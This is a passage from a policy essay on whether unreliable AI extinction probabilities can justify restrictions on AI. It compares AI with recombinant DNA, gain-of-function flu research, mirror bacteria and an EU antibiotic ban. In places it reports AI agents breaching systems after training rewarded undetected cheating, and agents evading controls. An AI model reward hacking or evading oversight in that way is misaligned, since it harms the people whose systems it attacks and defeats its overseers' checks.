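The dollar value assigned to a life is another weak point in the formula. Agencies derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, so it may mean little when applied to the loss of everyone at once. If the risk of extinction were 1%, the formula would justify spending up to $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year, to reduce it to 0.9%.

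Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of calculation fails for AI extinction because nobody has sound numbers to put into it. They do not object to it in general, and their autumn 2026 follow-up for AI as Normal Technology credits effective altruists with using it to show how badly prepared the world is for biological disasters.

### Pascal's wager

The $1 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test even if the probability of extinction is one in a million, and so would a similar programme against any other hazard to which someone assigned that probability. A thousand such hazards would together justify spending up to $8 trillion.

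Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager applies to a more extreme version of this reasoning, which treats extinction as infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives. Any nonzero chance of extinction, whether 10% or one in a trillion, then gives an infinite expected loss. Comparing expected losses therefore gives no reason to prefer a policy that leaves a 1% risk of extinction to one that leaves a 10% risk.

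Very large finite values have almost the same effect. If the official counts 80 trillion future people, ten thousand times the present population, then cutting a one-in-a-million risk by a tenth is worth $80 trillion, as much as she got for a 1% risk when she counted only people alive today. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the related point that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. When physicists feared in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not.

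But the comparison with Pascal's wager does not answer Hubinger, because it applies only to people who concede that the probability is tiny and demand sweeping action anyway. If the risk of extinction is 10%, cutting it by a tenth is worth $800 trillion, without counting future people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would have drastic implications for policy, but they argue that nobody has good grounds for the 1%.

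### Policies that need no extinction probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help on balance even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A formula shows how this avoids the need for a forecast. Let *B* be a policy's ordinary benefits, *C* its cost, *p* the chance of extinction, *r* the share of that risk the policy removes, and *L* the loss if everyone dies. The net benefit is

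*B* − *C* + (*p* × *r* × *L*).

If a policy's other benefits exceed its cost and it does not increase the risk of extinction, it is worthwhile whatever the probability of extinction is. Suppose better computer security for hospitals costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of damage from ordinary criminals. A government should pay for it even if AI could never cause extinction, and any reduction in that risk is an additional benefit.

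The 2025 essay calls such policies robust, meaning that they stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Its main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a society to resist, absorb and recover from harm. Some of the proposed measures protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. Others build government expertise, require transparency from developers, or create early-warning systems and whistleblower protections. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition between AI companies, open model releases and several regulators instead of one, though they admit these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

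In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as a precedent. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years. Attackers could use them too, but defenders knew their own systems better and made the programs a routine part of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, since for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They call for similar AI-assisted testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few security staff, and for better screening of orders for synthetic biology.

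Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

The 2025 essay also recommends reducing uncertainty through joint projects between researchers who disagree and research into how criminals actually use AI. It suggests judging every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. That test can support either side in the dispute over open models, because outsiders can study an open model more freely, while a company can more easily monitor how people use a closed one.

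Milestone forecasts also fit this approach, especially those about effects that matter directly, such as changes in employment or in military spending on AI. An official could use a forecast of job losses to plan retraining schemes without taking a view on extinction.

### The evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance

An official who stops asking for extinction probabilities still needs to find out what experts know. Lohn illustrates his alternative with a six-sided die of which she has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. She can give three different answers about the next roll:

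- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, or 17%, because she knows of one star among six sides.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after she removes the evidence against a star, is 4/6, or 67%, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- **Probability** is 1/3, or 33%, if she assumes that the unseen sides resemble the ones she has seen.

The gap between 17% and 67% exists because she doesn't know what is on the die's other three sides. If she turned the die over, all three answers would become the same number.

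For AI, the same method can show where a disagreement lies. Lohn takes 0.1% and 25% as the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration. Both groups could, in principle, put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%. The sceptics would arrive at 0.1% if they put the evidence against it at 49.95% and their ignorance at 50%. The concerned group would arrive at 25% with 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance. An official who learned this should ask the sceptics what evidence makes them so confident. (Lohn suspects from the groups' arguments that they actually disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe too.)

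The distinction also affects how to combine experts. Suppose one independent expert says 15% and another says 20%. If both mean that they have some evidence for catastrophe and know nothing else, their combined Belief is

1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%.

If they mean that all their remaining evidence points the other way, a standard rule gives 4.2%. The official can't use the two percentages alone to tell which result is right.

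Lohn's figures are still judgements, and he tells policymakers to be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. A government could not use them to justify a ban to someone who rejects Hubinger's 10%. Plausibility is especially easy to misuse because it is 100% for any danger that nobody has evidence against, even an invented one. Lohn expects that high values for AI might lead to more aggressive policy. His questions are more useful than his arithmetic because an expert who answers them has to set out the evidence on each side, which officials can then check.

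### Whether restrictions would increase the risk

Englander objected that Narayanan and Kapoor could not know that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The 2025 essay gives reasons for the claim but no number, and mostly discusses nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. If many products relied on a few approved models, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the approved companies' researchers could study the most capable models closely. A government that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model.

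These concerns are sensible, but they are the same kind of argument as Carlsmith's, and opposing arguments are easy to find. For example, AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the 2025 essay, the group asks whether a government that wanted to cut off money to terrorists quickly would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

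Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim that nonproliferation would make catastrophe more likely without weakening their argument much. To deny that a halt passes a cost-benefit test, they only need to show that nobody knows whether it would reduce the risk. The claim is also an unsupported forecast, so a government that refuses to act on unsupported forecasts can't give it as a reason for rejecting a halt. In one passage of the 2025 essay, they say only that nonproliferation "might" make catastrophe more likely, which is much easier to defend.

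### Whether robust policies work if the risk is high

Englander also said that robust policies should help if the risk is high. Hospital security and whistleblower protection pass this test, since it is hard to see how they could make extinction more likely. Promoting open models may fail it. Suppose a programme to promote them brings $100 billion in ordinary net benefits but raises the chance of extinction by a hundredth of its current level. With the figures from the earlier example, the programme is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below one in 8,000 and harmful if it is above, so the official again needs an estimate of that chance to decide.

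Narayanan and Kapoor respond that governments should promote competition and open releases cautiously, and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This works for policies that a government can reverse, such as how many regulators it has, but not for a released model, which nobody can recall. By their own definition, promoting open models is therefore not a robust policy, and their support for it depends on a judgement that AI will stay controllable. They have a better case for merely allowing open releases, because the burden of proof is on those who want to forbid them.

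A policy can also do no harm if the risk is high and still achieve very little. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops most criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. Its members think a superhuman AI would be more like the agency, and that defenders could not rely on their own AI systems if those were also working against them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the 2025 essay that defenders have advantages too, such as the ability to examine the inside of a system they suspect. The two sides disagree about how capable AI will become, and choosing robust policies does not settle that disagreement.

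### Speculative risks

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may turn out to be zero and more research could show whether it is. Asteroid 2024 YR4 is one of their examples, because it was always going to either hit Earth or miss, and astronomers only had to measure its path. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

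The AI Futures Project reads this argument as advice to neglect the risk from AI, and rejects the distinction between AI and nuclear war. It argues that someone who knew the whole future would also put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too: on Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. The group concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

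It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard selectively. They worry that AI will erode trust between people, yet nobody has a precise model of that either. The 2025 essay offers some support for such worries by citing the great social disruption that the industrial revolution caused. But if a historical parallel is enough to justify preparing for one risk, critics can fairly ask why a strong argument is not enough to justify preparing for another.

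The AI Futures Project's main complaint is that people treat uncertainty as if it were safety. In early March 2020, some commentators expected Covid to keep spreading at the rate they could already see, while others thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most things change slowly. The project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess without waiting for proof. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the commentators who expected Covid to keep spreading had case counts to extrapolate from, whereas no similar count exists for loss of control over AI.

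Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should still respond to speculative risks. They recommend research to find out whether the risk is real, and expect defences against human attackers to also protect people from misbehaving AI. The AI Futures Project shares their support for transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and describes the pair as "maybe 75% allies".

The remaining quarter includes measures that would be useful only if the danger is real, such as research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. In the formula, *B* is close to zero for these measures, so a policy of choosing only what helps even if the risk is negligible would exclude them. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on risks, but they think existing safety research focuses too much on what AI could do and too little on how people use it. The AI Futures Project replies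 that papers on problems such as bias already outnumber those on catastrophic loss of control by at least ten to one at major conferences. The legitimacy premise doesn't rule out funding either kind of research, because research doesn't restrict anyone.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies, including his own, to slow their work so that safety measures could keep up. His plan, as described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, starts with independent safety reviewers inside the companies, then moves to common industry standards across democratic countries and eventually to global agreements, along with strict limits on exports of AI chips. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier*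 (2026) welcomed the idea of a voluntary slowdown but doubted that companies planning enormous stock market listings would restrain themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's published views suggest they would support some parts of this plan more than others. They support independent audits, and their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. In the same essay, they call export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but expect them to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. Their 2025 essay says that global agreements would need more cooperation than governments have ever managed, because so many organisations already know how to build capable models.

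Proponents of the argument are much more hostile to licences for new models and to limits on open releases. They challenge anyone who proposes such controls to say where they would end and whether, for example, governments would also stop AI researchers from moving between countries.

The argument does not rule out a company slowing down voluntarily, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that private decision-makers may use extinction forecasts. It gives Anthropic no reason to ignore its own head of alignment science. They also agree with Amodei that time is valuable, since they want governments to use any delay to strengthen their defences, but they disagree with people who want the state to impose a long delay.

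Their larger complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other dangers. The new preface to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* calls the culture around p(doom) counterproductive because it narrows the idea of AI safety to superintelligence and extinction. The follow-up essay says that attacks by swarms of AI agents over the summer received only a tiny fraction of the coverage that Coxon's resignation later did. Neither shows that attention to extinction came at the expense of other dangers, and it may have made lawmakers readier to listen to warnings about cyberattacks too.

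Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Narayanan and Kapoor find his wording somewhat exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study. Security researchers can test how far current agents get in such an attack, and a government could act on the results without first settling on a probability of extinction.

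## Whether the same standard would forbid policy on other new hazards

Security researchers can test swarms of AI agents because such swarms already exist. Scientists and governments have also acted against dangers that nobody had observed and whose probability nobody could calculate. Critics can use those cases to argue that Narayanan and Kapoor demand too much:

1. If the lack of a justified probability rules out restrictions on AI, it also rules out restrictions on every other unprecedented hazard.
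2. Some restrictions on unprecedented hazards were right.
3. So the standard is too strict.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether the first is true depends on exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out, and whether the second is true depends on what people knew and did in particular cases.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the kinds of experiment they considered most dangerous. They gave no probability of harm, and acknowledged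 that they had little data and that the risk was only potential.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, such as better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as tests and experience revealed no special hazard.

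The feared harm never appeared, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the pause was reasonable at the time, because it lasted only about seven months and covered experiments that few laboratories could do. The pause is a weak counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor, since the scientists stopped voluntarily and NIH only attached conditions to its own grants. Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better counterexample, because in 1977 its council made safety rules binding on recombinant DNA work throughout the city, including at Harvard. The council acted after a panel of residents had studied the question, also without a probability to rely on.

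### Viruses that spread more easily

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might allow it to. Critics feared an altered virus would escape.

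*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the danger of this research from accident records. US laboratories with the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections of workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, although their lowest inputs (7 billion people, 24% infected, 1% of those dying) give about 17 million.

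Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, reached a very different answer from the same accident records. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, then cut it by 65% for vaccination and then by 80% for antiviral drugs. For a staff of ten, that is less than one infection in a million years. He also divided the chance of further spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

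| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected, per year | 0.2% per laboratory | Under 1 in a million for his facility |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Escapes that spread | One in about 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than one in 33 billion years |

The highest estimates on each side differ by a factor of more than 30 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factors of ten for precautions and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious at best. They also noted that a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15%, close to their starting figure.

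Their best objection concerned three accidents in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Fouchier's estimate depends on safeguards such as airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff, which would not have protected the people who received the material. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that such a mistake infected someone, and a 5% chance that the infection then spread, that path alone would lead to one escape every 2 million years on average, more than 16,000 times Fouchier's rate.

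Narayanan and Kapoor treat wide disagreement as a sign that forecasters of AI extinction are guessing. The two sides in the dispute over laboratory escapes disagreed far more than the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, whose medians differed by a factor of about 170. Yet laboratory escapes are a real danger. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. So wide disagreement about a number is a poor reason to dismiss the hazard. The accident records let readers see which factors the two sides disagreed about and compare them with real accidents, although the records did not produce agreement.

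### What the US government did about it

The U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause in new funding for some of this research on 17 October 2014, two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate. Similar calculations were already in print, but the announcement cites recent safety incidents and gives no probability. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. About 18 NIH projects possibly met this definition. Agencies could still fund urgent work, and the pause did not cover routine study of natural viruses.

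Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause because nobody had made a rigorous and impartial estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use the lack of a sound estimate to argue against restrictions on AI. They reach opposite conclusions from the same gap in knowledge because Lipsitch and Inglesby put the burden of proof on the people who want to do the dangerous work.

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to measure the risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain why their firm could not provide the absolute figure NIH had requested. Human error was the largest source of risk, but they found only one set of measurements of it from biological laboratories and had to borrow error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They could say which experiments were riskier than others, but not how risky any of them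 was. A later article, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, nonetheless cites their report as implying a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that such research in the United States would start a pandemic.

Ritterson and Casagrande regretted the missing number. They wrote that without it nobody could settle what level of risk was acceptable, and that this distracted from the policy questions. They asked for a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one US aviation adopted after a 1974 crash killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but its warning had not reached the rest of the industry.

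The government decided without an absolute figure. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services ended its part of the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals one at a time. In seven years it considered only four, approving two with changes, funding the safer part of the third and rejecting the last. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) goes further and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful in specified ways.

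### Mirror bacteria

The closest parallel to AI extinction is the danger from mirror bacteria, which scientists first publicised widely in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. In the journal *Science*, 38 researchers warned against building a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

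Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and the researchers who warned against making them thought it would take at least a decade. They had no past cases and no calculated probability, and nobody has a record of forecasting anything similar. By Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, they could not have convinced a sceptic of any particular probability. They still recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it was safe, even though some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits on such work should be.

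A ban on mirror bacteria seems reasonable even without an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Scientists can test some steps of the argument for it safely, for example by checking whether immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, which cannot reproduce. A ban would also do very little harm, because nobody depends on mirror bacteria and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without them. Anyone who supports this ban accepts that a government may prohibit something because of a catastrophe that has never happened.

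### Pandemic preparedness

Narayanan and Kapoor support more spending on pandemic preparedness. This is consistent with their view that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, because ordinary pandemics have a reference class. Fouchier notes that influenza pandemics occurred about every 30 years over the last century. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

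Preparing for pandemics at $2 per person would have cost about $15 billion a year, while a pandemic that cost 5% of the world economy would have done about $4.4 trillion in damage. If preparation halved that damage, it would pay for itself even if such a pandemic came only once in about 140 years, without counting the lives saved. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 50 million people, so an interval of that length is plausible.

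*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. These estimates are no better founded than those for AI, but nobody needs them to justify preparing for another pandemic like the 1918 influenza.

### Homeland Security's risk analysis and the Pfizer judgment

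Two official decisions give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk of terrorism by combining the chance of an attack, the chance that it would succeed and the damage it would do. In 2010 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the department's methods. It found that only the methods for natural disasters were adequate for making decisions. The others fell short because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

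Terrorists also adapt. If the government guards one airport better, they may attack another, so analysts can't estimate the chance of an attack separately from the defences. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, makes a similar point about people who might misuse dangerous pathogens. An AI system that resisted human control could create the same problem. The committee advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, but it did not suggest that the government stop guarding airports. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise distinguish rejecting a number from ignoring a danger.

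The other decision came from a European Union court in September 2002. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer, sued. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

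The court held that authorities may take a precaution only if the available scientific data provide adequate evidence of the risk. A purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically, is not enough. But authorities do not have to wait for proof of the harm or a complete assessment of its likelihood and severity. The court found that the EU had met this test and upheld the ban.

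The judgment helps Narayanan and Kapoor less than the passage about hypothetical risk suggests. Pfizer lost even though it could reasonably reject the EU's reasons and an official committee supported its position. EU law therefore allows a government to restrict a company's freedom because of a disputed belief about danger, if enough evidence supports that belief.

### Whether the essay forbids action or only numbers

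Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they object to unsupported numbers, not to action. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they say they do not want governments to do nothing about existential risk from AI. All of the cases above fit this reply, because nobody needed a probability of disaster to pause recombinant DNA research, stop funding the ferret experiments or warn against mirror bacteria. The first premise of the objection is therefore false if it refers only to numbers.

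But the reply also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting AI. If Cambridge could regulate its laboratories without a probability, the lack of one cannot by itself rule out a restriction on AI. They then have to rely on the premise that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Taken strictly, this premise would have forbidden the ban on virginiamycin. It would also forbid Congress from extending the pathogen rules to privately funded laboratories, because virologists such as Fouchier reasonably dispute the danger. Epstein says that extension would need new legislation or regulations. The objection that the standard is too strict therefore succeeds against this version of the premise.

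Narayanan and Kapoor could adopt a more flexible version of their standard. They already write that a government's explanation matters more when a policy imposes a large burden, and even more when that burden falls unevenly. Under the flexible version, a light restriction could rest on disputed evidence, and only a heavy one would need evidence that almost everyone accepts.

This would let them distinguish most of the cases from a halt to AI. The 2014 pause affected about 18 NIH projects, and Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the money could go to safer influenza research with comparable benefits. A halt to all advanced AI would affect a technology with uses in most industries, and nothing else would provide the same benefits. A narrower rule could preserve many more of those benefits. For example, a government could require companies to test hacking agents only on networks that are securely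 cut off from the internet, and the companies would learn almost as much from the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that some of the other hazards had a demonstrated mechanism. Viruses have escaped from laboratories, and influenza has spread around the world. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that analysts can list the events that would turn an accident into a pandemic and estimate each from historical data, though with great uncertainty. This is a good reply for the ferret experiments, but not for recombinant DNA in 1974 or for mirror bacteria, because nobody had seen either cause harm.

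Some of the ways AI can cause harm have already been demonstrated. The essay in the Breakthrough Journal attributes the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach to training that rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks and a badly secured test environment. Its authors see no sign that the agents had wills of their own, but still think such software could do terrible damage. They also argue that extinction is the wrong test for safety policy. They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. That possible death toll is reason enough for a government to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

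### Where a lower standard would lead

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they put the chance of aliens landing within ten years at 80%, readers would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. If high stakes and uncertainty were enough to justify a policy, governments would have to prepare for aliens too. Chappell argues that anyone who dismisses the danger from AI must either be confident that it is negligible or be willing to ignore a danger that is not negligible, and he finds both unreasonable. Someone who feared aliens could make the same argument about them. Chappell would have to explain why people can reasonably be confident that the danger is negligible for aliens but not for AI, and he could not do so by citing a measured probability for either.

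US officials faced a similar problem with pathogens. A scientist could propose to build any imaginable virus on the grounds that the world should be ready for it. From 2017, under a rule Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, officials could fund the creation of an enhanced pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic. For any other pathogen, the research might be the only way the disease could ever arise. Reviewers could apply the rule using evidence about how viruses evolve, without estimating a probability. Epstein criticises the 2024 version of the policy for leaving the principle out.

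### A rule that fits the cases

A similar rule could cover new hazards in general. It would let a government restrict an activity because of a harm that has never happened if doubters also accept the evidence for the main steps towards that harm. When some of the steps are still conjecture, the restriction should be narrow and impose little burden, or be easy to reverse.

| Hazard | Evidence for the steps | Cost of restriction | What the rule allows |
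|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Scientists could make the organisms, but nobody had tested the harm | Low | A short pause, then graded precautions |
| More transmissible viruses | Laboratory escapes and pandemics have both happened | Low where safer research exists | A funding pause and case-by-case review |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists can test some steps separately | Very low | A ban on building them |
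| AI agents that attack outside computers | It has happened | Low | Binding rules on testing and containment |
| Extinction through loss of control of AI | Agents have evaded controls, but the later steps are conjecture | Very high for a general halt | Research and cheap precautions |
| Alien landing | None | Any | Nothing |

Price, who used the Challenger disaster to argue for a low bar, would probably object that the rule is too lax for extinction risks, since nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The rule does allow a ban before anyone has demonstrated the harm, as with mirror bacteria, but only if the ban would sacrifice little. It also leaves officials to judge how much evidence is enough, as the Pfizer court did.

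Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can argue that superintelligence belongs in the same category as mirror bacteria. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so nobody depends on one, and people could keep using the AI systems they already have. This is a better argument than any that relies on Hubinger's 10%. But it is harder to define what to ban in AI. A chemist can tell a mirror-image protein from a living mirror cell, whereas AI developers improve general-purpose systems gradually, and nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence. A ban broad enough to be safe would therefore also stop many systems that people want. It would stop far fewer if researchers could show that most of the danger comes from one identifiable kind of work, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision.
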